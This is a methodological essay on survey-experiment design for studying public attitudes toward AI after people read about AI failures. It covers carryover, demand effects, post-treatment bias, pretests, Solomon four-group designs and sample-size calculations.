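Asking people about a familiar system after they see a failure, but before they complete the general scale, could change the result. In the scandal experiment, students who recalled the scandal and then rated the three individual politicians trusted politicians in general more than students who had not recalled it (5.5 against 4.1). They seem to have based their general rating on their ratings of the individuals. If people see an AI failure and rate ChatGPT before they rate AI in general, their general rating might likewise rise.

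Well-informed people should change their ratings less if more considerations come to mind. If the nurse had nine considerations in mind instead of four, with the same average of 3.25, the staffing story would lower the nurse's rating by 0.225 instead of 0.45. Schwarz and Bless cite an election study in which earlier questions had less influence on later political judgements as the vote approached, presumably because people had more relevant information in mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that people with a settled opinion can retrieve an overall judgement directly, so they may not need to average anything.

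However, people who know a lot about an issue do not always have a settled opinion. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, which covered 1,174 respondents and six issues, found that earlier questions had larger effects on people whose beliefs were both mixed and important to them. A hospital doctor who knows a lot about AI's benefits and failures, and cares about both, could be easier to sway than a colleague who knows less but made up their mind years ago.

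The AI studies provide only indirect evidence on this. In Longoni and colleagues' study of unemployment benefits, algorithmic transference did not vary with people's scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms. The effect was also about as large among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34 standard deviations) as in a nationally representative sample (0.35). But in a separate study of 400 people, those who were more uncomfortable with new technology showed a larger gap between algorithms and people.

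How much people know about the failure may also matter. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) surveyed the same voters before and just after a major scandal broke near the end of an election campaign. Trust in other politicians fell among those supporters of the candidate involved who knew most about the scandal. The closest equivalent for AI would be enthusiasts who follow every report of a failure. They would score well on a literacy test, but the test would not measure their enthusiasm or any doubts they have, so researchers who want to predict whose ratings will change should measure mixed feelings as well as knowledge.

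## What goes wrong when the attitude is measured only after negative cases?

A researcher studying how people's attitudes toward AI relate to their reactions to its failures has to decide when to measure the attitudes. Suppose 300 people read five cases in which AI did harm, rate how much they blame the AI in each, and then complete the GAAIS. The researcher concludes that the public has a rather negative view of AI and that people with negative views blame it more. Both conclusions could be wrong, even if every participant answered carefully and honestly.

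Published studies use several variants of this order. Participants in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* read that an AI had given dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital, and rated who was responsible. They then completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to see human qualities in non-human things. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants completed the AIAS-4 after rating their trust in one AI model. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, gave the GAAIS last but still called the scores "prior attitudes". Other researchers have used the opposite order. Li and colleagues, for example, asked about sentiment toward generative AI before participants read about chatbot failures.

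### Five faults behind one number

If people complete the attitude scale only after the negative cases, the researcher has no baseline and cannot tell how much the cases, or anything else, lowered their scores. An average of 2.8 on the five-point scale could come from people who began at 2.8 and did not react to the cases, or from people who began at 3.2 and dropped by 0.4.

Carryover, the influence of earlier material on later answers, is the most obvious thing that could have lowered the scores. Participants still rate AI as a whole, but the cases weigh more heavily in the rating than they would have the day before. Attitudes fell after Kox and Beretta showed people the incidents. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that articles about the dangers of AI changed readers' views within one session.

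If negative cases change what people take "AI" to mean, they answer about the AI in those cases, and their opinion of AI in general may not have changed. Someone who has just read five cases about recruitment software may take the statement that AI systems make many errors to be about recruitment software. Agreeing would then be reasonable, but it wouldn't show what they think of AI in general.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tried to prevent this. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. Each person divided the fault in two cases among those involved, and did so three times as the rules changed. At the end, participants were asked to think about the generative AI they actually use and rate its agency (its ability to think and act) and experience (its ability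 to feel). The researchers wanted to know whether people who see AI as more human are also more likely to blame it.

The instruction should help clarify which AI systems the questions refer to, but it cannot undo the effect of the preceding cases on the answers. Assigning 20% of the fault to an AI system may lead a person to credit everyday chatbots with more agency. A correlation between agency and blame could therefore mean that seeing AI as human leads people to blame it, or that blaming an AI makes it seem more human.

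Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to think the researcher expects a particular answer. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people learned at the outset that the study was about "public perceptions of AI and moral violations", and each then read three scenarios in which an AI did something wrong. Joo did not ask about AI in general, but if a general scale had followed, most participants could have guessed that a low opinion of AI would fit the study. Some people give the answer they think the researcher wants, while others resent the pressure and answer more favourably than they otherwise would.

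Demand differs from carryover because the answer no longer matches the person's view. A participant who calls AI sinister to be helpful might tell a friend the same evening that it is mostly harmless. The scale cannot separate that participant from one whom the cases really alarmed. In simplified form,

later score = prior attitude + carryover + change of referent + demand + error,

and the researcher observes only the sum.

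The size of these terms depends on which cases the researcher selected. Joo based the scenarios on real incidents in which AI showed violent videos to children, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, discriminated against disabled people, gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines and censored important news. Joo acknowledges that these may not represent the full range of moral violations involving AI. The gap is bigger for a general attitude, because even a fully representative sample of violations leaves out ordinary use. AI incident databases, a common source of such cases, do not list successful uses, such as accurate translations and effective spam filtering.

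A set of only harmful cases pushes everyone's attitude in the same direction. If one team shows people fatal accidents and another shows them wrong restaurant opening hours, the two teams' average attitude scores may differ even if they sampled the same population. Brauner and colleagues instead chose their 71 topics to cover the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. A participant might have rated "AI creates many jobs" alongside "AI considers humans as a threat".

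### Why a high alpha gives no warning

Cronbach's alpha depends on how the answers to different items vary together, not on how high or low they are. If the cases lower everyone's answer to every item by half a point, and nobody hits the bottom of the scale, the average falls by half a point, but the variances, correlations and alpha do not change. Factor analysis starts from the same correlations, so it cannot detect the fall either.

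Alpha can even rise if some people react to the cases more strongly than others. In the earlier example of four items, attitude and error each contributed a variance of 1 to every answer. Now suppose that each person's reaction to the cases shifts all four of their answers by the same amount, and that this shift has a variance of 0.25 across people and is unrelated to their prior attitude.

| | Without cases | After cases |
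|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average from prior attitude | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the average from the reaction | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the average from error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between two items | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Share of variance due to prior attitude | 80% | 67% |

Measuring attitude only after negative cases makes the score a worse measure of people's prior attitude. It also raises Cronbach's alpha, because answers to the items now reflect a shared reaction to the cases as well as the attitude.

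Alpha accounts for error from the choice of items but not error connected with the passing of time (Cortina, 1993). Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003), in *Beyond alpha*, studied transient error, which affects a person's answers on one occasion but not on others. They found it in measures of ability, personality and emotional traits, and it was especially large for emotional traits. Researchers who rely on alpha overestimate reliability because alpha misses this error.

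A reaction to harmful cases resembles transient error, but it also distorts the average because the cases push most people in the same direction. Good and bad moods, by contrast, partly cancel out across a sample. A retest could miss the problem if participants reread the cases before completing the scale again. Those who reacted strongly the first time would probably do so again, and the two sets of scores would correlate well.

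In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine that their health insurer had covered less of their costs than they had expected. Participants learned whether the company claimed to use AI and whether AI had in fact calculated their coverage. Three questions about their "prior" attitude toward AI came at the end. These had an alpha of 0.98, with a range of 0.97 to 0.99 across the four versions of the story. The high alpha shows that people answered the three questions consistently, but it would have been just as high if the story had lowered every rating by a full point.

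### How a false correlation arises

Carryover can also make prior attitude seem to explain judgements that it had nothing to do with. Let *A* be a person's attitude before the study, with a variance of 1. Let *d* be how strongly the person reacts to these particular cases compared with other participants, with a variance of 0.25. For example, someone who once lost a job because of faulty software might react strongly to a case about recruitment without having disliked AI in general. The reaction lowers the later attitude score, *M*, and raises blame, *Y*:

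M = A − d

Y = d + e

Here *e* stands for everything else that affects blame, and has a variance of 0.75. Suppose that *A*, *d* and *e* are all unrelated. Prior attitude then has no correlation with blame, since nothing in the equation for *Y* depends on *A*. But *M* and *Y* both contain *d*, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −0.25. The variance of *M* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the variance of *Y* is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Therefore,

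correlation of M and Y = −0.25/√(1.25 × 1) = −0.22.

A study with about 155 participants would have an 80% chance of finding this correlation statistically significant. The researcher would probably report that people with negative attitudes toward AI blame it more, when the cases that made some people blame the AI also lowered their attitude scores. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

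The same process can exaggerate a real relationship. If prior attitude truly correlates at −0.30 with blame, and the reaction again accounts for a quarter of the variance in blame, the later score will correlate with blame at −0.49. If the reaction instead lowers the attitude score without affecting blame, it acts as noise and weakens the correlation to −0.27. A researcher with only the later scores therefore cannot tell whether the observed correlation is too strong or too weak.

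The model assumes that whatever makes people blame an AI also lowers their opinion of AI, which may not always be true. In another of Joo's experiments, some participants read about an AI with a name, an age and hobbies, and others read about the same AI without these details. Participants blamed the humanlike AI more (3.03 against 2.36 out of 7), but they did not like it less, trust it less or feel more threatened by it. They rated only the AI in the story, so the humanlike details may still have affected their attitudes to AI in general.

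This doubt also applies to a correlation that Nyilasy and colleagues found, although their scenario was not about an AI failure. They asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Participants used a slider to show whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes in this task, explained their choice in writing, and then completed the GAAIS. GAAIS scores correlated at 0.41 with preference for the AI, and the researchers concluded that "prior AI attitudes positively influence perceived ethicality".

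The influence could also have gone the other way. A person who has just written down why an AI would be more honest than a human may rate AI more favourably a minute later, if only to be consistent. In the model above, a reaction that raises both ratings would need a variance about half that of prior attitude to produce the whole correlation of 0.41. That seems a lot for a short text about clothing suppliers, so some of the relationship is probably real, but its strength is unknown.

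A study that measured attitudes first also suggests that they can matter. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants reported their general attitudes toward AI before reading about a healthcare platform's adviser, whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was an AI in two versions of the story and a human in the third. People with more positive attitudes toward AI blamed the adviser less. The story could not have produced this result by changing their attitude scores, because they reported their attitudes before reading it.

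### How controlling for attitude distorts an experiment

Random assignment gives the researcher a fair comparison, but adjusting it for the later attitude score can spoil it. Suppose that half the participants, chosen at random, read severe cases and the rest read mild ones. Let *Z* be 1 for severe cases and 0 for mild ones, and suppose that

Y = −0.5A + 1.0Z

M = A − 0.6Z.

People with better prior attitudes blame the AI less. Severe cases raise everyone's blame by exactly 1.0 and lower the later attitude score by 0.6. Because random assignment gave the two groups the same average prior attitude, the unadjusted difference in their average blame equals the true effect of severity, 1.0.

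Now the researcher controls for attitude, perhaps to make the estimate more precise. This amounts to comparing people who have the same later score but read different cases. Take two people who both end up at 0:

| Cases read | Later score (M) | Prior attitude (A) | Blame (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The person who read the severe cases must have started with a better opinion of AI to end up at the same score. That better opinion reduced their blame by 0.3, so the severe cases seem to have raised blame by only 0.7. The same is true at every value of *M*. Since A = M + 0.6Z, substituting into the equation for blame gives

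Y = −0.5(M + 0.6Z) + 1.0Z = −0.5M + 0.7Z.

This is post-treatment bias, the error that comes from controlling for or grouping by something that the study's own material has changed. The adjustment matched people who had started out with different attitudes, although it was meant to compare similar people.

In this example, none of the effect of severity on blame works through attitude. The later attitude score does not appear in the equation that determines blame, and it could hardly have caused blame that participants had assigned before they saw the scale. The missing 0.3 comes entirely from the adjustment, so it would be wrong to conclude that 30% of the effect works through attitude.

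More generally, the adjusted estimate is the true effect plus *bk*, where *b* is the effect of prior attitude on the outcome and *k* is how far severe cases lower the later score. If a better attitude increased the outcome instead of reducing it, with *b* at +0.5, the estimate would be 1.3. If *b* stayed at −0.5 but the true effect were only 0.2, the estimate would be −0.1, and severe cases would seem to reduce blame.

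Splitting participants into AI enthusiasts and sceptics by their later scores causes the same problem. If prior attitudes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the researcher divides people at a later score of 0, the estimated effect of severe cases on blame is about 0.79 among the "enthusiasts" and 0.83 among the "sceptics". Both estimates are too low, since severe cases raised every person's blame by 1.0. The error arises because severe cases also moved some mild enthusiasts into the sceptical group, which left only unusually keen people among the enthusiasts and added fairly favourable people to the sceptics.

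Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) demonstrated such errors with real data in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office, on a four-point scale, and how liberal or conservative she was.

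The endorsement lowered support by 0.214 points on average. When Montgomery and colleagues controlled for how far participants thought Eid's ideology was from their own, the estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer significant. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 among people who saw Eid as ideologically close to them and lower it by 0.460 among the others.

The reversal occurred because the endorsement made Eid seem more conservative. People who felt close to Eid after reading about Trump were more conservative than those who felt close to Eid without reading about Trump, so the comparison involved people with different politics. Recording participants' own ideology before the experiment did not prevent this, because the distance also depended on their view of Eid's ideology, which they gave afterwards.

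Researchers commonly control for a variable that the experimental material could have affected, or use it to group or drop participants. Montgomery and colleagues found this in 35 of 75 articles with experiments, published between 2012 and 2014 in three leading political science journals. In nine of the 35, the researchers' own results showed that the material had affected the variable.

A researcher might also drop people to deal with demand characteristics, by asking participants what they thought the study was about and removing those who guessed correctly. But severe cases probably make the purpose easier to guess, so this would remove different kinds of people from the two groups. The groups would then no longer be comparable, despite random assignment.

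The bias is small if the material hardly changes the attitude. In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's experiment, people who learned that AI had calculated their insurance coverage rated AI only 0.11 standard deviations lower than people who learned that it had not. Attitude toward AI correlated at 0.21 with attitude toward the insurer. By the formula above, controlling for attitude toward AI would shift the estimated effect on attitude toward the insurer by about 0.02 standard deviations. When the researchers made this adjustment as a check, their main result barely changed.

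This result is fair evidence against the worry that any bad story about AI makes attitude scores collapse. However, the harm was mild, participants read only one story, and the data are also compatible with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations. The average difference could also be near zero because the story made some people more hostile to AI and others more sympathetic to it.

### The case for measuring afterwards

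Measuring attitudes after the negative cases is right if the researcher wants to know what people think of AI when they have just considered its harms. Jurors, members of a citizens' assembly and voters during a public scandal are all in that position, and their attitude when they decide may matter more than the one they held a week earlier. Carryover is then part of what the researcher wants to measure. A changed referent and demand characteristics are still faults, because a juror who is thinking only of recruitment software, or trying to please the researcher, is not giving a considered opinion of AI.

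Defenders of this order can also point out that measuring attitudes before the cases would not capture them free of outside influence either. People form real opinions partly from news of failures, and a participant who read about a chatbot scandal that morning brings that story into any baseline.

This is true, but the mix of stories matters. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of three decades of *New York Times* coverage of AI that found more optimism than pessimism, and another study that found more negative headlines after the launch of ChatGPT. Ordinary news contains both successes and failures, in proportions that change over time. A baseline score reflects whatever mix people have encountered, while a score taken after five harmful cases also reflects the researcher's selection. The argument from real life is strongest when the cases resemble the news people see, and researchers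 have to show that resemblance before relying on the argument.

Asking about the attitude first can also change how people respond to the cases. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in Kenya on whether politicians gain support by talking about land rights. Asking people beforehand how secure their own land was might have made them think about the subject already and weakened the effect of the speech. Similarly, someone who has just agreed that AI is dangerous may read the next case as confirmation and assign more blame than they otherwise would.

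How often this happens is uncertain. Blackwell and colleagues cite two recent studies in which the timing of such questions made little difference, but neither was about AI, and one of the research teams warned against generalising from its findings. If a researcher mainly wants to know how people judge the cases, and does not use the attitude score to explain those judgements, putting the scale last is a sensible way to keep it from influencing them.

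### What the later scores can support

Researchers can still estimate the effect of randomly assigned cases when they measure the attitude afterward. In the example with severe and mild cases, the plain comparison correctly shows that severity raised blame by 1.0 and lowered the later attitude score by 0.6. It does not show how severity lowered the score. If severe cases also made the purpose of the study more obvious, some of the 0.6 may come from participants giving the answers they thought were expected, not from a change of mind.

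Researchers can also still measure the effect of other randomised material when everyone reads about harm. Nyilasy and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two versions, in which the clothing company needed someone either to enforce existing rules or to decide what the rules should be. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 out of 100 for enforcing rules and 34.5 for deciding them. This comparison does not depend on the GAAIS scores, so doubt about whether those scores measured "prior" attitudes does not affect it.

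Researchers cannot estimate the public's average attitude toward AI if they measure it only after negative cases. If a representative sample averages 2.8 after reading five harmful cases, that figure describes people who have read those cases, and it would be a mistake to report it as the opinion of the public, who have not read them. Weighting the sample by age or education cannot correct this, because everyone in the sample has read the cases.

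Comparisons between groups are valid only if the groups reacted equally to the cases. Suppose women average 2.7 after the cases and men 2.9. Both groups may have started at 3.1, with women reacting more strongly to cases about discrimination in recruitment. The 0.2-point gap would then come from the choice of cases, and cases about faulty military drones might have produced a different gap. Similarly, if a team repeats the study every year with the same cases, scores may rise only because the cases have become familiar.

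Measuring attitude only after negative cases most weakens the claim that prior attitude causes people's judgements. A correlation between blame and a later attitude score may mean that attitude shaped blame, that blaming the AI changed the attitude, or that the cases affected both. Adding age, education or AI literacy to the analysis does not show which explanation is right, because none of these variables measures what participants thought of AI before reading the first case.

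## Which study designs avoid or estimate the distortion?

Depending on what they want to find out, researchers who study reactions to AI failures can measure general attitudes before participants read the cases, compare participants who read different material, or do both.

| Research question | Suitable design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| What does the public think of AI? | General scale before any cases | The scale may influence later answers |
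| Does prior attitude predict blame? | Pretest in the same session or, better, days earlier | A second session costs money and loses participants |
| Do harmful cases change general attitude? | Randomly assigned control group, plus a pretest | The pretest may shrink the effect |
| Is the harm responsible, or just reading about AI? | Control group that reads about the same systems working normally | Matched cases take time to write |
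| How far does the order of a study distort its scores? | Random order of scale and cases | Only half the sample gives a prior attitude |
| Does a pretest change the effect of the cases? | Solomon four-group design | A very large sample |
| Does the change last? | Control group and delayed follow-up | Dropout |
| What do people think just after considering harms? | General scale after the cases | No measure of prior attitude |

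### Asking about AI first

Putting the general scale before the cases takes no extra work. Lundgren and Tallberg used this order in their survey of seven countries. Respondents first answered four questions, including whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and how predictable its consequences are. They then chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the risk ratings came first, the proposals cannot have produced the link between perceived risk and a preference for safety by changing those ratings.

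The researchers also tried to keep the early questions from pushing people in one direction by using seven-point scales with balanced ends. Each set of proposals opened with a short text that gave similar space to benefits and risks. Even so, someone who had just called AI a risk may have favoured safety to be consistent. Everyone answered in the same order, so the researchers cannot tell from the data how often this happened. The questions about trust in technology companies came after the proposals, so the proposals could have influenced those answers, but not the earlier risk ratings.

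By repeating a pretest after people see the material, researchers can also measure how much each person's answers changed. For example, before and after showing people articles, Hou and colleagues asked them whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society.

Moving the pretest to a separate session, days earlier, gives people time to forget their answers and makes the link between the scale and the cases less obvious. It doesn't remove every influence, since Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks. Some participants also won't return for the second session. If the researcher assigns cases only when that session begins, the dropout makes the sample less representative but leaves the groups comparable.

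### Does a pretest change later answers?

Besides priming people to think about danger, a pretest may lead them to repeat their earlier answers so that they don't seem fickle (consistency), or to guess that the researcher wants to see a change (demand).

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies that tested these worries by comparing designs with and without repeated measurement. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeated measurement made the estimates much more precise. Many researchers have since cited this work to justify measuring an outcome twice.

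In a larger test, repeated measurement reduced the measured effects by an average of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. For *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) had 13,163 US adults take part in six experiments on subjects such as foreign aid, genetically modified organisms and welfare. For each person, they randomly chose four experiments to include repeated measurement and measured the outcome only once in the other two. They ran the six experiments in three samples, and the effect was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

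Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most experiments, because it roughly halved the standard errors. In their simulation of a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations with about 400 people, it raised the chance of a significant result from 52% to 89%. The estimate was too small, but it was still closer to the truth on average. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were almost equally accurate, so researchers with a large sample who need the exact size of an effect may do better without a pretest. The abstract of a revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, is slightly more cautious and recommends repeated measurement for "many" applications.

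Researchers often put the two measurements as far apart as a survey allows, but this made little difference. The effects shrank very slightly more when the measurements were further apart. Most people finished these surveys in only 5 to 10 minutes, so they did not test a gap of several days. Many participants also seemed unaware that their answers had changed. In the three experiments that asked, half of the people whose answers had changed reported that their views had stayed the same.

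None of the six experiments was about AI, and they measured opinions on particular policies rather than a general attitude. A 20-item scale could have more influence than a single question because it raises more worries, or less because people can't remember 20 answers. *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments* (Christiani, Kelly and Morgan, 2026) describes how a blunt questionnaire could hide an effect by priming the control group too. If the GAAIS makes everyone think of sinister machines, people who then read neutral cases will answer like those who read harmful ones.

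*Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), based on five surveys with 15,159 people, suggests that tired participants rushing through a scale at the end of a study is a minor problem. This finding concerns how late a question appears, so it doesn't show that a general AI scale is safe to use straight after five AI failures.

### How many participants a pretest saves

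Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between people who read harmful cases and people who read neutral ones. With the usual 5% significance threshold,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations and r is the correlation between the pretest and the later score. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Without a pretest, r is 0 and the study needs about 392 people per group. If the pretest correlates at 0.8 with the later score and the researcher controls for it, the number falls to about 141. The pretest accounts for 64% of the variance in later scores, which leaves only 36% as noise.

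The saving is smaller if the pretest also shrinks the effect. The last column of the table assumes the 20% reduction that Jordan and colleagues found, which lowers an effect of 0.2 to 0.16.

| Correlation with later score | People per group, effect stays at 0.2 | People per group, effect shrinks to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| No pretest | 392 | Not applicable |
| 0.6 | 251 | 392 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 141 | 221 |
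| 0.9 | 75 | 117 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the shrinkage cancels the entire gain in precision. Measurement error lowers the correlation, which is a good reason to use a reliable multi-item scale for the pretest. In the three experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups, standard errors typically fell by 41%, which implies a correlation of about 0.8.

Controlling for the pretest works better than subtracting it from the later score. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, subtraction requires about 157 people per group, while controlling for the pretest requires 141. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction requires as many people as using the later score alone. A study that measures only one group, before and after, would need 79 people in total, which may explain the design's appeal despite its lack of a comparison group.

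### Random order and control groups

A researcher can randomly assign half of the participants to complete the scale before the cases and the other half to complete it afterwards, instead of giving everyone a pretest. The difference in average attitude between the halves estimates how much the cases changed the scores. The difference in average blame estimates how much the scale influenced judgements of the cases. Nobody answers the scale twice, so people have no earlier answers to repeat.

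Randomizing whether people complete the scale before or after the cases also shows whether the correlation between attitude and blame depends on the order. If the correlation is −0.30 when the scale comes first and −0.49 when it comes last, the cases may have produced much of the scale-last correlation. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 310 people in each group. The scale-first correlation can also be distorted, because people may adjust their blame to fit the attitude they just expressed.

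Blackwell and colleagues analysed a Kenyan experiment that randomised the order in this way, asking about land security either before or after a campaign speech. The speech seemed to win more support from people who felt insecure about their land, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two halves of the sample. Combining them is risky because it assumes that neither order distorted the answers.

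The control group's reading material, if any, determines what the comparison measures. If the control group reads nothing, the difference between groups includes the effect of being reminded of AI. If it reads about the same systems working without incident, the difference comes from the failures. Comparison with a group that reads about human errors shows whether AI failures affect attitudes toward AI more than failures in general do. Using only positive cases would leave the same ambiguity as the favourable reports in the health-chatbot experiment.

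The groups also need the same pretest. Nikolova and Angrisani asked one group how much they knew about AI developments and the other about scientific developments. Each question suited the texts that followed, but the answers can't serve as a common baseline.

A researcher can reduce the number of participants needed by showing everyone both harmful and neutral cases, in random order, and giving the scale after each set. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026; not the researchers who ran the health-chatbot experiment) explain that this works only if carryover from the first set is equal, on average, in the two orders. Suppose harmful cases lower scores by 0.4 and half of this effect persists into the second round, while neutral cases have no carryover. The first round correctly shows a difference of −0.4. In the second round, the people now reading neutral cases are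 still 0.2 below their usual level, so the difference is only −0.2. Averaging the two rounds gives −0.3, and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

Many researchers test for unequal carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test of the main effect. When they added an artificial carryover of 0.20 scale points to real data, the test did not detect it. They recommend arguing for equal carryover on substantive grounds and reporting how unequal the carryover would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For AI failures, equal carryover is hard to defend, so the main result should come from the first round.

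### The Solomon design and its price

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, measures the influence of the pretest directly. Researchers randomly assign both whether people take a pretest and which cases they read. The scores below are invented.

| Pretest | Cases | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Harmful | 2.90 |
| Yes | Neutral | 3.10 |
| No | Harmful | 2.80 |
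| No | Neutral | 3.05 |

Reading about harmful cases lowers scores by 0.20 with a pretest and by 0.25 without one, so the pretest shrinks the effect by a fifth. In the two neutral groups, which don't read about harm, taking the pretest raises later scores by 0.05.

Detecting such a small influence requires a very large sample. If the cases lower scores by 0.2 standard deviations and the pretest reduces this effect to 0.16, the researcher has to detect a difference of 0.04, which would take about 78,000 people if only later scores are compared. Jordan and colleagues crossed pretests with treatments in much the same way, and obtained 78,978 responses by having every participant complete six experiments. Researchers running a single AI study should usually use that estimate. A Solomon design makes more sense if they suspect a large distortion. For example, about 3,140 people would be enough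 to detect a pretest that halves an effect of 0.4.

### Following people up later

A delayed follow-up shows whether a change in attitude outlasts the session. It needs a control group to separate that change from wider shifts in opinion. It may also reduce demand effects, since after several weeks people may no longer connect the scale with the cases.

The main danger is that different numbers or kinds of people drop out of each group. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a study of misconceptions, not attitudes toward AI, but its dropout rates differed between groups. After ten days, 5.6% of people who had discussed their misconceptions with an AI had dropped out, compared with 6.4% of those who had held a neutral conversation with it and 0.8% of those who had read a textbook. After two months, the figures were 11.2%, 20.0% and 8.0%.

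The people who dropped out had held their misconceptions about as strongly as those who stayed, but this doesn't show that similar people left each group. Suppose 20% of one group and 8% of another drop out of an attitude study, and those who leave would have scored half a standard deviation lower than those who stay. The remaining groups will then differ by 0.06 standard deviations even if the cases had no effect. Researchers should report dropout for each group and compare the earlier attitudes of the people who left each one.

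### How much do demand effects matter?

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tried to create demand effects. They repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants and gave a random selection of them a hint about the study's purpose, the hypothesis itself, or the direction of effect the researchers expected. On average, this information did not change the results. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected changed the results only in some cases.

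This is strong evidence that knowing the purpose of an online study doesn't usually lead people to confirm its hypothesis. However, the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays the researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that demand effects may be missing because participants take in so little of what they read. If so, the result may not hold for studies of AI failures that exclude everyone who fails a comprehension check, because the remaining participants are the most likely to notice what the researcher wants.

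de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used similar messages to estimate how large demand effects could be. Across 11 standard tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest", but 0.13 is not small for someone looking for an effect of 0.2. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the newer evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough, with bounds as a further safeguard.

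An AI researcher could calculate such bounds by telling one randomly assigned group that people usually rate AI lower after reading the cases, and telling another that they usually rate it higher. If the two groups' scores hardly differ, demand probably explains little of the result.

### Did the scale change its meaning?

Researchers can also use random order and control groups to test whether the scale is invariant between people who have read the cases and people who have not. When the same people take a pretest and a later test, this is called longitudinal invariance testing. The model must then allow each item's errors to correlate across the two rounds, because people may have a lasting reaction to the item's wording.

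Suppose the cases lower scores on the reverse-scored item about AI making many errors by 0.9 points and on the other seven negative GAAIS items by 0.1 each. The subscale score falls by (0.9 + 7 × 0.1)/8 = 0.2, but by only 0.1 without the errors item. Reporting this as a general rise in worry of 0.2 would be misleading. Invariance tests can reveal this kind of uneven change.

Scoring risk and usefulness separately helps for the same reason. The contrast between perceived risk and attitude in Liu and Zhang's health-chatbot experiment is an example.

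Researchers can check for a changed referent by asking straight after the scale, "Which AI systems or uses did you mainly have in mind when you answered?" If 10% of the control group and 45% of the people who read about recruitment software name recruitment, reading the case has probably changed what the second group took "AI" to mean. Some people may name the case only because they have just read it, so the answers are only rough evidence. Because the question comes after the cases, using the answers to exclude people or adjust the results would introduce post-treatment bias.

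Open answers take time to code, but language models can help. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), another account of the survey by Mun and colleagues, used one to sort people's written reasons into categories, then compared its labels with 100 examples coded by human annotators. Agreement ranged from moderate to almost perfect depending on the category, so researchers should check each category separately.

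### Rescuing a study that measured attitudes only afterwards

A researcher who measured attitudes only after presenting harmful cases can still compare randomly assigned versions of the cases. To estimate how far the cases moved the average score, the researcher can recruit new people from the same source and give them only the scale. If 300 original participants average 2.8 and 300 new ones average 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap is 0.3 with a margin of error of about 0.1. Because people were not randomly assigned to the two samples, part of the gap may come from recruitment or recent news. If the survey company has the original participants' earlier answers about AI, those provide a better comparison than the new sample.

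Researchers cannot recover the original participants' prior attitudes by testing a new sample, but they can calculate how strong a shared reaction to the cases would have to be to produce the correlation between attitude and blame. In the earlier model of a false correlation, prior attitude and blame each have a total variance of 1, and the reaction accounts for part of the variance in blame. A reaction with variance v then produces a correlation of −v/√(1 + v). A correlation of −0.4 is harder to dismiss as a product of the reaction than one of −0.1, because it would need a reaction with about half the variance of prior attitude (0.49/√1.49 = 0.40) rather than about a tenth.

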